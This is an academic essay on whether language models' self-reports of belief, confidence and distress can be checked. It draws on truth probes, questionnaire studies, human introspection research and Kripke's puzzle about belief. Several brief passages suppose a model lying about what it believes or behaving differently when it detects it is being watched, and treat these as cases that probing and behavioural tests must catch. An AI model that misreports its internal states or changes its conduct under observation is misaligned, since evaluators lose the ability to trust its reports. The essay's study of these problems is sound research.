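| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated, probe trained on affirmatives only | Negated, probe trained on some negations too |
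|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify a negated statement whenever it classified the original correctly, so it would score around 18% on scientific facts. The actual scores were higher but still worse than guessing. In the last column, the training set included the affirmative version of every test statement, along with negations from the other subject. A probe could therefore learn that "The earth orbits the sun" is true and still do little better than chance on sentences denying such facts. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not elsewhere.

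More varied training data would help only partly, because researchers can label a statement only if they know whether it is true, and most such statements are easy to verify and widely believed. On these statements, a probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed will score as well as one that detects truth alone. The two probes may give different results on contested statements, such as "a higher minimum wage raises unemployment", which are the ones we would most like to use a probe on.

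Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search takes pairs made up of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains the probe to make the average of

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

as small as possible. The left-hand term penalises pairs of values that don't sum to 1. The right-hand term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the model tags one member of each pair as true and the other as false, a probe that reads the tag will satisfy both demands. Burns and colleagues often reached an accuracy above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers to the same questions. For GPT-J, the only one of their models with the decoder-only design of today's chatbots, accuracy was just 62.1%.

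However, the formula does not include truth, and a probe can satisfy it more easily by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. The probe largely did this when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30b. In the last layer, its average value was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to remove the grammatical difference between the two groups, but the same rescaling did not remove it here.

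Better rescaling might fix that fault, but coherence alone still could not distinguish truth from other properties. For any property *P*, the probability that a statement is true and has *P*, plus the probability that it is false or lacks *P*, equals 1. "True and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as "true". The method also cannot recover credences. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure.

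None of this shows that models lack beliefs, and later probes have done better. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review work suggesting that many of the early problems are surmountable. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements are clearly separated in the representations of sufficiently large models, and they could change how a model treated a statement by intervening on those representations. Bürger and colleagues found two directions where earlier researchers had looked for one. One tracks truth in general, while the other also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. This plausibly explains the early failures. If the two directions agree on affirmative statements, a probe trained only on those cannot distinguish them and may follow the wrong one on negated statements.

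### A test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to decoder-only models. They probed the residual stream, where each token has a list of numbers that every layer adds its results to. They also probed single attention heads (the "heads" of the title), the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

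Their probes were linear, as in the formula above, so they could do little computation of their own. They were also tested against controls. A common control is to train the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels. If that probe still does well, it is memorising its training examples, and its success is weak evidence about the model.

Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which satisfies accuracy. To test use, they steered activations along the directions the probes had found, which reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose probabilities match how often statements are true, and by testing probes on datasets they had not been trained on. The results were particularly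 encouraging for single heads. They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism, which requires a state to do only a few of the central things that beliefs do.

The steering result answers the worry about the uncle, because a direction that changes behaviour is not just information that the probe has extracted. Moderate coherence is a more serious weakness for checking self-reports. If "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not dangerous" receive different values, a model's report could match one and contradict the other. The finding on uniformity also leaves open whether a direction that works well in all the domains it was learned from would work in a domain that the training data left out, which is where we would need a probe to learn something new.

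### Working out beliefs from the whole system

Even a good truth probe only classifies statements that somebody has chosen in advance. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, has the larger goal of explaining what a system does in terms of all its important propositional attitudes. He argues that finding the system's concepts would not be enough. If the patterns for "bridge" and "safe" are both active, the model may be representing the bridge as safe or as not safe. Even if it represents the bridge as safe, it may believe this, have it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

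Chalmers builds on David Lewis's version of radical interpretation, the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about the person, whereas Davidson's has only behaviour to go on. This difference matters for a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. An interpreter who saw only its conversation would have no reason to deny that it has beliefs, but one who also knew how it worked might. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not such machines, since they write text that appears nowhere in their training data.

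Lewis did not think anyone could carry out his task on a person. For an AI system, Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its surroundings. Developers have nearly all of these. Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a delivery planner might read "Goal: deliver the parcel by noon. Judgement, credence 0.8: the bridge is safe." Anyone could then compare a self-report with the log. Chalmers does not require the entries to be beliefs in the full human sense, and allows "generalised" attitudes that even a thermostat could have.

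Inferring a model's attitudes from facts about its computation requires principles about what makes a state represent one thing and not another. On some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about. On others, what it represents depends on what it makes the system do. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, illustrates both. Goldstein and Levinstein recount that probes could be used to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations so that a probe would classify a black piece as white, the model made moves consistent with the altered board.

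Real thought logs are still a long way off. Standard probing needs a separate probe for every proposition and a set of examples whose truth is known. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame the first limitation. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, and used a third to match names with countries. From these they could read off that Greg lives in Italy without a probe for that sentence. But their method covers only a small artificial world.

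### The objection that probes need behaviour as an anchor

Friedman and Duede think these methods are too fragile to tell us what a model believes. The results depend partly on which concepts researchers look for. In Othello-GPT, classifying squares as black or white gives very different results from classifying them as "mine" or "yours". A probe for truth has the same weakness if "widely believed by experts" fits its labels equally well.

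Friedman and Duede's main worry is that current probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it. In Michael Bratman's sense, people accept something when they treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not they believe it. On the same evidence, an engineer might treat a bridge as unsafe when planning a school trip and as safe when crossing alone. Beliefs change with the evidence, whereas acceptance also changes with what is at stake. A state of acceptance could influence a model's output, apply across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it might pass the tests for belief. They argue that to tell the two apart, we must vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. The same kind of test is needed to find out whether a model's beliefs are fragmented, with different ones active in different contexts.

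Friedman and Duede compare the situation with neuroscience, drawing on a 2017 article by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and researchers had studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that broad signals were mainly used for communication and that prey produced narrow ones. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism. Friedman and Duede argue that AI researchers should likewise first study how a model behaves as its instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history change, and then look inside it with hypotheses drawn from that behaviour. They do not reject interpretability, but they doubt that it will provide the largest part of the answer.

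Their argument also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's case for starting inside the model, which relied on language models having little behaviour to observe. Models can now run code and send emails, so there is much more to observe. Herrmann and Levinstein's own standard of use also requires checking a representation against behaviour.

However, behaviour leaves some of the same questions open. Suppose that crossing a bridge would save time worth 1 unit and a collapse would cost *L* units. A model with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is safe should advise crossing only if

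0.8 × 1 > 0.2 × *L*,

which means that *L* must be below 4. If the model advises crossing when *L* is 2 and advises against it when *L* is 10, its credence may have stayed at 0.8 while it weighed the costs. Or it may simply treat bridges as unsafe whenever a lot is at stake. Both explanations fit the advice. A reading from inside the model could help to separate them, because the value for "The bridge is safe" should stay the same in the first case and fall in the second. Looking inside is also useful if a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching, a possibility that Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

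The best reply is therefore to test probes under the variations that Friedman and Duede recommend. Millière and Buckner likewise want researchers to combine carefully controlled behavioural experiments with interventions on a model's internal states. Giving this reply means conceding that a probe that has passed only on lists of encyclopaedia facts has not yet been shown to measure belief. Friedman and Duede are also right that designing the data to distinguish belief from acceptance is a research task in itself.

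### What a self-report has to match

For a representationalist, a self-report measures a belief if it agrees with a probe that has been validated independently of the report. If researchers train the probe on the model's own answers, agreement shows only that the probe can predict what the model will say. The probe's training labels should therefore come from the facts, and the tests should include cases where the report and the belief are likely to differ, such as conversations in which the model is instructed to lie.

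Comparing a model's stated confidence with a probe's probabilities needs more care than comparing yes-or-no answers. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that the probe's probabilities are not automatically the model's credences, because training penalises only the probe for the probe's errors. A probe could read 0.95 for a bridge the model is only 80% sure about. Until researchers establish what the probe's scale means, it is safer to test whether the model states more confidence in bridges with higher readings.

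Suppose a model says a bridge is safe, but the probe gives that statement a value of 0.1. The model may be lying, or it may lack access to the state that guides its advice. The probe may equally be tracking something other than truth, or the model may have no single belief about the bridge. Neither the probe nor the report deserves trust by default. A sensible first step is to check whether the probe has passed tests on similar statements. If it has been tested only on statements about capital cities and chemical elements, its reading for a bridge is weak evidence.

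Researchers can run a stronger check by pushing the activations towards "safe" and seeing what else changes. If the model starts routing deliveries over the bridge it previously avoided, the probe has found something that guides the model's actions, and researchers have good reason to trust the probe's reading over the model's report. If only the wording of its answers changes, the probe may have found a direction that concerns how the model talks about safety. If nothing changes, the reading gives no reason to doubt the report.

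Millière and Buckner describe a related test that uses a model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the model represented the subject as plural, and changing that representation to singular corrects the verb, then the representation was probably wrong and caused the mistake. Researchers could apply the same test when a model recommends a bridge known to be dangerous, by checking whether the probe reads "safe" and whether correcting the internal state corrects the advice. A probe that passes this test can detect false beliefs as well as true ones.

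Reports about preferences are harder to check by probing. Engineers can inspect bridges and label them as safe or unsafe, but nobody has comparable labels for reports such as "I would rather not do this task". Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about those goals. Until researchers have that information, a representationalist has to treat a model's reports about its preferences as untested.

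## The view that self-reports reflect training rather than internal states

When a model says that it would rather not do a task, a representationalist who cannot check the report suspends judgement. Sceptics about self-reports go further and argue that the report is evidence about the model's training rather than its preferences. Developers have trained the model to answer questions about itself in certain ways, and this training would explain the report whether or not the model has the preference. These sceptics can accept that models have beliefs and preferences, and doubt only that asking is a good way to find out about them.

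### Why training gives models little reason to look inward

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that little in a model's training would reward knowledge of its own states. In pretraining, the model predicts text that other people wrote, so information about its own activations would rarely improve its predictions. When it is then trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, it helps the model to represent what users like. Rewards for correct mathematics and code are the strongest candidate, because a model that could tell it was stuck might try another approach. But it can also tell this by rereading its working, just as it would assess someone else's. The essay accepts that estimating uncertainty may help a model avoid false statements, and that developers could deliberately train models to introspect.

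A further problem is that the word "I" in a model's output may not refer to the model. Suppose a model is predicting a thread on the discussion site Reddit in which one user asks another what they see when they look inward. The "I" in the reply refers to the user who is answering, so the model's own states have no bearing on what the reply says. A chat between a user and an assistant has much the same form.

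Even if a model's self-reports reflect its training, they could still be correct. A model writing dialogue for Spider-Man will have him praise justice in an interview and refuse when the Green Goblin offers to share control of the city. Both lines draw on what the model has learned about Spider-Man. In the same way, a single representation of the assistant could shape both what the assistant does and how it describes itself. An evaluator could then use the description to predict the assistant's behaviour, even though the model had not introspected. These considerations therefore remove a reason to presume that self-reports are true, without showing that they are false.

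### Three ways to measure a credence, and what is wrong with them

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers are measuring anything when they say how confident a model is. They argue that researchers mean these statements literally, that models may well have credences although the evidence is inconclusive, and that current techniques may not track those credences even if they exist.

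The claim that researchers mean these attributions literally needs an argument, because "the model is 75% confident" could be shorthand. It could refer only to the probability of the next token, but researchers also attribute confidence in statements about films and logic. Or it could refer to a number that engineers can extract and use. If such numbers were calibrated, matching how often the statements are true, they would be useful whether or not the model had credences. However, many of these researchers say they want models to be honest about their confidence. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if there is a fact about how confident the model is, beyond whether its numbers are calibrated. If researchers are speaking literally and models have no credences, all these attributions are false.

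The case for credences, or degrees of confidence, is that they might best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout, and credences about the layout would explain this ability. But Keeling and Street think that statistical patterns in language might also explain it. They also point out that a probe could predict truth from something other than belief, such as desires that happened to correlate with truth. Later probing and steering work, such as Mendozza and Søgaard's, has strengthened the case for belief-like states but has done less to show that those states come in degrees.

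The simplest technique is to ask the model how sure it is. Keeling and Street object that the program draws the answer at random from several possible ones, so whether the model states its credence correctly is partly a matter of chance. This objection rules out trusting a single answer, but repeated answers could still measure credence, just as bathroom scales that wobble by a kilogram still measure weight if the readings cluster around the right value. Keeling and Street suggest that a person's credence may also produce only a cluster of similar answers.

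A researcher might ask a model in 100 fresh conversations whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* and, if it answers "Yes" in 95 of them, infer a credence of about 0.95. But the count depends on settings that the researcher chooses. Suppose that at temperature 1 the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of "Yes" rises to 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at temperature 2. Many programs also discard unlikely words before drawing one. A program that keeps only the most probable words until their total probability passes 70% would keep only "Yes", so the model would give that answer every time.

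Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and discarding nothing, so that the draws follow the distribution the model learned. This suits a base model better than an assistant, whose probabilities also reflect which answers people preferred. Even with the distortions gone, they find no account of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. There is reason to think it often wouldn't, since someone who is 60% sure that a bridge is safe, and who has to answer yes or no, can sensibly say yes every time.

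The last technique reads the probabilities directly. It needs a rule for getting from tokens to a proposition, since a credence concerns whether the bridge is safe, while the model assigns probabilities to words. Suppose that after "Is the bridge safe?" the model gives "Yes" 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.20 and irrelevant words 0.05. The rules that Keeling and Street consider then give three different credences:

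| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add up all the words that mean yes | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.80 |

The rule in the top row doesn't count "Sure", which means the same as "Yes". With the rule below it, irrelevant words lower the measured belief that the bridge is safe. Dividing by the total probability for yes and no solves that problem but leaves out "Probably", which also expresses a view about the bridge's safety. "Probably" has a 20% probability, but the word itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. The probabilities also change when the question becomes "Is it true that the bridge is safe?", and neither wording is uniquely correct.

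These are good objections to treating any single output as a credence. They have less force against Smolin and Wilder's approach, which infers one variable from many questions and lets each question relate to it differently, so it doesn't equate the credence with any one output. But the approach has to assume that this variable is the model's credence, and a sceptic can ask why it couldn't be something that training put there.

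### A questionnaire built for language models

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, tested how far post-training shapes what models say about themselves. In an earlier study, the group had given 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires written for people. One dimension, the degree to which a model presents itself as having experiences, accounted for up to 47.1% of the variation between models. The group named it the Pinocchio Axis.

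The new theory splits this dimension into two products of post-training. Persona installation gives the model a warm self-description, in which it enjoys small things, becomes absorbed in stories and finds its life meaningful. Attribution gating makes the model less likely to claim distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky ambitions such as gaining power, though it can still attribute these to other people.

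The researchers measured each of the two tendencies with 24 statements, each in three forms. The first form was an item from an existing questionnaire, such as "Unable to relax". The second was a paraphrase of that item, such as "I find it hard to relax." The third was a new statement based on the definition of the trait, such as "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong." The model rated how far it agreed with each statement, in a fresh conversation every time. Its score was the average of 24 ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

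Of the original 50 models, 41 were still available and took all three forms. Scores for the same tendency on different forms correlated .84, where 1 is perfect agreement, while scores for different tendencies correlated only .27. No two forms shared a sentence, so stock answers to particular sentences could not have produced this pattern. The scores also persisted when items were repeated about eight months after the original study. A single item correlated .56 with its earlier result, and the average of 24 items correlated .93, because averaging cancels out much of the noise in single answers.

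The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. Among the quarter of models with the lowest distress scores, average agreement with the distress items was .19 when they answered as themselves and .47 when they answered as a typical human. Among the quarter with the highest scores, it was .54 and .58.

They then gave a final version to 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations, and 183 gave enough valid answers to be scored. The sample included 67 models tested both before and after post-training. The warm self-description rose in 62 of these, with a mean change of .20 across the pairs, and the average change was positive in every organisation. Distress scores showed no such common trend, with a mean change of .04 and individual changes ranging from a fall of .39 to a rise of .41. Larger post-trained models tended to have lower distress scores (a correlation of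 −.42), but size made little difference among base models (.11). Plisiecki and colleagues noticed the pattern with size only after collecting the data, so it needs confirming on new models.

The size of these changes is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers restricted base models to the numbers on the scale, because without this restriction a base model in a pilot test gave usable answers only about half the time at best. The assistants answered freely in a chat format, so the comparison combines the effect of post-training with that of the format. Second, some models tend to agree with whatever they read, and agreeing lowers the trait score on only four of the 24 statements on each scale. Models that became more inclined to agree also tended to show larger rises in warmth (a correlation of .51), so part of the rise of .20 may reflect a greater readiness to agree.

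One measure from the earlier study was not stable when the statements were reworded. For each item, the researchers had divided the variance in the models' answers as themselves by the variance in their answers as a simulated human. A high ratio was meant to show that the answer depends on whether a model presents itself as having experiences. When they recalculated the ratios using the same sentences, the new values correlated .54 with the old ones, about as high as the noise in single answers allows. The correlation was .39 with paraphrases and .11 with newly written statements. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the ratio is a property of the particular sentence. A single question that seems especially revealing of how models see themselves may therefore seem so because of its wording, although scores based on 24 statements remain consistent when the statements are reworded.

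### Why reliable answers may reflect a learned rule

A response policy is a learned rule for answering a certain kind of question. For example, a hotel might require its receptionists to say they are very well whenever a guest asks how they are. A receptionist there would give the same answer every morning, however the guest phrased the question. A questionnaire given to receptionists in many hotels would be highly reliable, but it would show which hotels had the rule, not how any of the receptionists felt. Post-training can create a similar rule in a model's weights, and the model will keep giving the same kind of answer as long as developers don't change those weights. Agreement across wordings rules out explanations tied to particular sentences, but it doesn't rule out a learned rule that covers the whole subject.

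The content of the items supports this explanation. The distress scale includes "My heart pounds or races", and the warmth scale includes a statement about volunteering one's time even when nobody asks. Neither is literally true of any language model. A model that agrees with such statements is at least producing a consistent character.

On Borsboom's causal account of validity, a scale is a valid measure of a real property if differences in that property produce the differences in scores. The scales may be valid measures of the models' trained style of self-description in this sense, but the same scores may be worthless as measures of distress. Plisiecki and colleagues recommend their questionnaire for auditing how models present themselves, and say that it cannot show whether a model has experiences.

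However, the data give less support to the idea that models are suppressing distress. A calm person would also report less distress than they would expect of a typical human, so the gap between .19 and .47 doesn't by itself show suppression. Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training are better evidence. In one Qwen model with 35 billion weights, the distress score fell from .47 to .08, and a gap appeared between the simulated human and the model itself where there had been almost none. But .47 is close to the middle of the scale, where a model would also score if it ignored the statements. Denial also isn't typical of assistants, since the median gap was .04 among post-trained models and .08 among base models.

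The study also asked each question in a new conversation, before anything had happened that might distress a model. It therefore compares models but cannot show whether a given model's report would change if its internal state did. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers alter a model's state and check whether its report changes.

Reports about bridges are harder to explain as products of training than reports about feelings. A developer can teach a model one friendly answer to "How are you?", but useful answers about safety have to differ from bridge to bridge. A model could still learn a rule for stating confidence, such as giving high figures whenever a question resembles familiar ones, regardless of what guides its advice. To support this explanation, a sceptic would have to show that the figures vary with how familiar the question is even when the model's advice and bets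 do not.

### What people get wrong about their own choices

People also give confident accounts of themselves that turn out to be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

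In another study, students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to prompt the brand Tide. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students tended to say that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. People would cite the quality of the knit rather than a pair of stockings' place on the table, because only the knit seems a plausible reason for preferring it. If this is right, an outsider who knows only the situation should give the same explanations as the person who made the choice. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate the applicant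 in four ways. The file varied between readers, with some versions including details such as that the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect a judgement.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
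|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where common sense is a good guide, but the outsiders did just as well (.98). For the other ratings, neither group could tell what had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness of a mental process only if it is both accurate and more accurate than an outsider's guess.

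They admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies don't show that people could never report such causes correctly. Critics later reanalysed the applicant study and argued that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. The stocking study is still a clear example of people giving a fluent explanation that omits an important cause.

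The comparison with outsiders also applies well to language models. Models learn from a great deal of text in which people explain their choices, so they can produce plausible explanations. Suppose a model says it rejected a bridge because of a cracked beam. If another system, given only the bridge's description and the verdict, offers the same explanation, then the report is no evidence that the model has special access to its own reasons. The report may still be correct, just as the readers were about intelligence. Researchers can also check the true causes more directly in models than in people. They can remove the crack from the description and rerun the same model with no memory of the first run, whereas Nisbett and Bellows had to compare different groups of people.

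It is less clear that the findings cast doubt on reports of belief. The passers-by were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but they knew which pair they had chosen. Someone could similarly be right that they think a bridge is safe and wrong about what convinced them. However, the distinction between what people believe and why they believe it is not always clear. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell led students to change their opinions by having them write essays against their own views. The students reported their new opinions but said they had held the same opinions a week earlier.

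People's reports of hunger or a headache usually fit with what they do next, and listeners know such states from their own experience. Models' reports lack this background, so a sceptic can question whether models' self-reporting works at all, rather than treating its errors, like human ones, as occasional failures of a system that generally works.

### How to check an instrument when nothing better exists

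Keeling and Street say that researchers lack a mechanism guaranteeing that a model's answers reliably reflect its credences. The main reply to the sceptics is that new instruments never come with such a guarantee. An experimenter who wants to check whether mercury rises by equal amounts for equal increases in temperature already needs a thermometer to measure those increases. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang has traced how scientists overcame this circularity. At first they had to justify thermometers by their rough agreement with how hot or cold things felt, but thermometers eventually became the standard by which people correct those feelings.

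We can come to trust an instrument over the evidence that first justified it. A familiar experiment shows how we can lose trust in our sensations. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A bucket of water doesn't normally have two temperatures at once, so at least one of the sensations must be wrong.

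Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, points out that reports about the mind rarely contradict one another so directly, so he considers a harder case. One bucket feels cold and another much warmer, but the thermometer gives the same reading for both. The buckets could differ in temperature. But sensations and thermometer readings agree so often that by far the best explanation is that temperature causes both. If a careful search finds nothing wrong with the thermometer on this occasion, the best explanation of the conflict is that the sensation is inaccurate.

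Mckilliam applies the same reasoning to mental images. Some people say that they see nothing when they try to picture an object, and for a long time nobody knew whether their experience was unusual or only their description of it. Then researchers found physical differences. If one eye sees a green grid and the other a red grid, people see the two colours alternately, and imagining green beforehand makes them more likely to see green first. People who report no mental images show almost no such effect. Their pupils react normally to bright objects but not to imagined ones. If someone reports vivid images but shows none of the physical effects, and the experiments have no detectable fault, that person is probably mistaken.

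The opposite case, in which someone denies having images but shows all the physical effects, is harder to interpret because the denial may be mistaken or the images may be unconscious. A model that denied distress while showing other signs of it would raise the same problem. Its training might have changed the report without changing the state, or the signs might come from a process that involves no distress.

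Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, argues that we can trust people's judgements about their own minds when the accuracy of those judgements helps to explain an ability that relies on them. The same reasoning applies to perception. A person who regularly finds the way home must mostly be seeing the streets correctly, since luck would not explain repeated success.

Researchers could use this idea to test a model's stated confidence. Suppose a program looks up a bridge's inspection record whenever the model says it is less than 60% sure, and otherwise accepts the model's answer. If the program makes fewer mistakes than it would by looking up the same number of bridges at random, the model's statements carry information about when it is likely to be right. Researchers could then apply the outsider test by checking whether another system can choose which bridges to look up just as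 well from the questions alone. If it can, the model may only be recognising obscure bridges. This test would not show that "80%" means a credence of 0.8, because the program's success depends only on the order of the figures.

Researchers can therefore reject the demand for a guarantee, but they still need indicators that agree because of the state they want to measure. Post-training makes these hard to find because it can also make indicators agree. A model trained to be friendly will both describe itself as warm and write warmly, so the match doesn't show that it feels warmth. Pupil size is a good check on people's reports of mental images because they have little control over it. Similarly, the best checks on a model's reports would be measures that its training did not target.

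Researchers can check a model's statements of belief and confidence against the facts about bridges, probes trained on other facts, and what the model does when the evidence changes. When these disagree, researchers can look for the cause and correct whichever indicator is at fault. Reports of distress are much harder to check, because no outside facts show when a model is distressed and nobody has yet established another sign of it.

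## When saying something counts as believing it, and who is speaking

When Ana says that it will rain, her friends conclude that she believes it will rain. Evaluators make the same inference when they go from "the model says that the bridge is safe" to "the model believes that the bridge is safe". The philosopher Saul Kripke set out the principles behind this inference in "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) and showed that they cause problems even when the speaker is honest and clear-headed.

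### Pierre and the two Londons

According to Kripke's principle of disquotation, if a normal speaker of a language thinks about a sentence and sincerely assents to it, the speaker believes what the sentence means. We get from the words to the belief by removing the quotation marks, so if Ana sincerely assents to "It will rain", she believes that it will rain. A stronger version adds that speakers who are not holding back believe only what they are disposed to assent to. Kripke's principle of translation is that if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is true there too.

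Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. From what he hears about London he concludes that it is a pretty city, and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a shabby part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He never realises that the city he lives in is the one he calls "Londres". He tells his neighbours "London is not pretty", and he would still tell a French friend "Londres est jolie". Sider, in the handout *Kripke*, lays out how the principles then lead to a contradiction:

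1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty.
4. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so by the stronger version of disquotation he does not believe that London is pretty.

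Lines 2 and 3 give Pierre contradictory beliefs. Lines 2 and 4 are worse, because there we contradict ourselves in describing him.

Pierre has made no mistake in logic. He doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, so he can't find a conflict by comparing his two opinions. Kripke also gives a case that needs no translation. Someone hears about Paderewski the pianist and, on another occasion, about Paderewski the Polish statesman. Because he thinks politicians are rarely musical, he takes them for two men, and he both affirms and denies "Paderewski had musical talent". A rational speaker's answer can therefore change when we ask the question in another language, and sometimes even when we repeat the same words.

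Unlike Pierre, a language model can usually say that Londres and London are the same city. If it still gives opposite answers in French and English, ignorance of that fact doesn't explain them. But the model may have the information and fail to use it on a given occasion, as people sometimes do.

Kemmerling (2006), in *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription*, blames the principle of disquotation, which he thinks should apply only under normal circumstances. He compares it to the generalisation that ripe lemons are yellow, which a lemon painted blue doesn't refute, although a new variety that ripened to blue would. Pierre's circumstances are abnormal because he is disposed to assent both to one sentence and to another that would normally express the opposite opinion. Kemmerling argues that the two dispositions cancel out as evidence, so we can't credit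 Pierre with either belief from his words alone. His English neighbours can credit him with the belief he expresses in English, because they have never heard him speak French.

An evaluator who has tested a model only in English is in the neighbours' position. Concluding that the model believes the bridge is safe may be reasonable until someone asks in French and gets the opposite answer. After that, neither answer alone is enough to establish what the model believes. Kemmerling suggests that Pierre's friends would then ask him what he really thinks. An evaluator can likewise show the model both of its answers, though the model may only be agreeing with the more recent one when it replies. Kemmerling's amendment would also be of limited help if opposite answers turned out to be common in a model, because the principle would then not apply in the model's normal circumstances.

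### The conditions a model may fail

The qualifications in Kripke's principle and the one Kemmerling adds each rule out a familiar kind of human case, and each raises a different doubt about models.

| Condition | What it excludes in people | Why it is in doubt for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | someone who thinks "pretty" means "large" | some philosophers deny that models mean anything by their words |
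| Reflection | slips and snap answers | a model may produce "Yes" before it has done any reasoning |
| Sincerity | lies, jokes and lines in a play | training or a role may fix the answer, whatever the model believes |
| Normal circumstances | Pierre | the model may give the opposite answer under another wording |

Reflection is the easiest condition to arrange. An evaluator can let the model reason before it answers, and sample the reasoning several times to see whether it reaches the same answer. Sincerity is much harder to arrange. A sincere speaker assents to a statement because they believe it, so an evaluator can't first establish that a model is sincere and then infer what it believes. We presume that other people are sincere unless we have a reason not to, and a lifetime of dealing with them supports that presumption. For a model, the support has to come from something other than its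 own assurance, such as its advice about the bridge or a well-tested probe.

### From assent to a credence

Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, build an account of credence directly on assent. Their Minimal Assent Connection starts from the question "Is it the case that *p*?" A model minimally assents to *p* if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" as the next token. To get a degree of belief, they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and call the total *as*(*p*). The total for all the ways of disagreeing is *ds*(*p*). The model's credence is then

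*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

This is the rule that gave 0.80 for the bridge when Keeling and Street compared ways of turning token probabilities into a credence.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave "I am sure that *p*" out of the list of ways to agree, because they want to compare that claim with the model's credence. A rational speaker claims to be sure only when their credence is high. If "I am sure" counted towards the credence, we would be checking the self-report partly against itself. Leaving it out lets an evaluator check whether a model that says "I am 80% sure" also has a *cr*(*p*) near 0.8.

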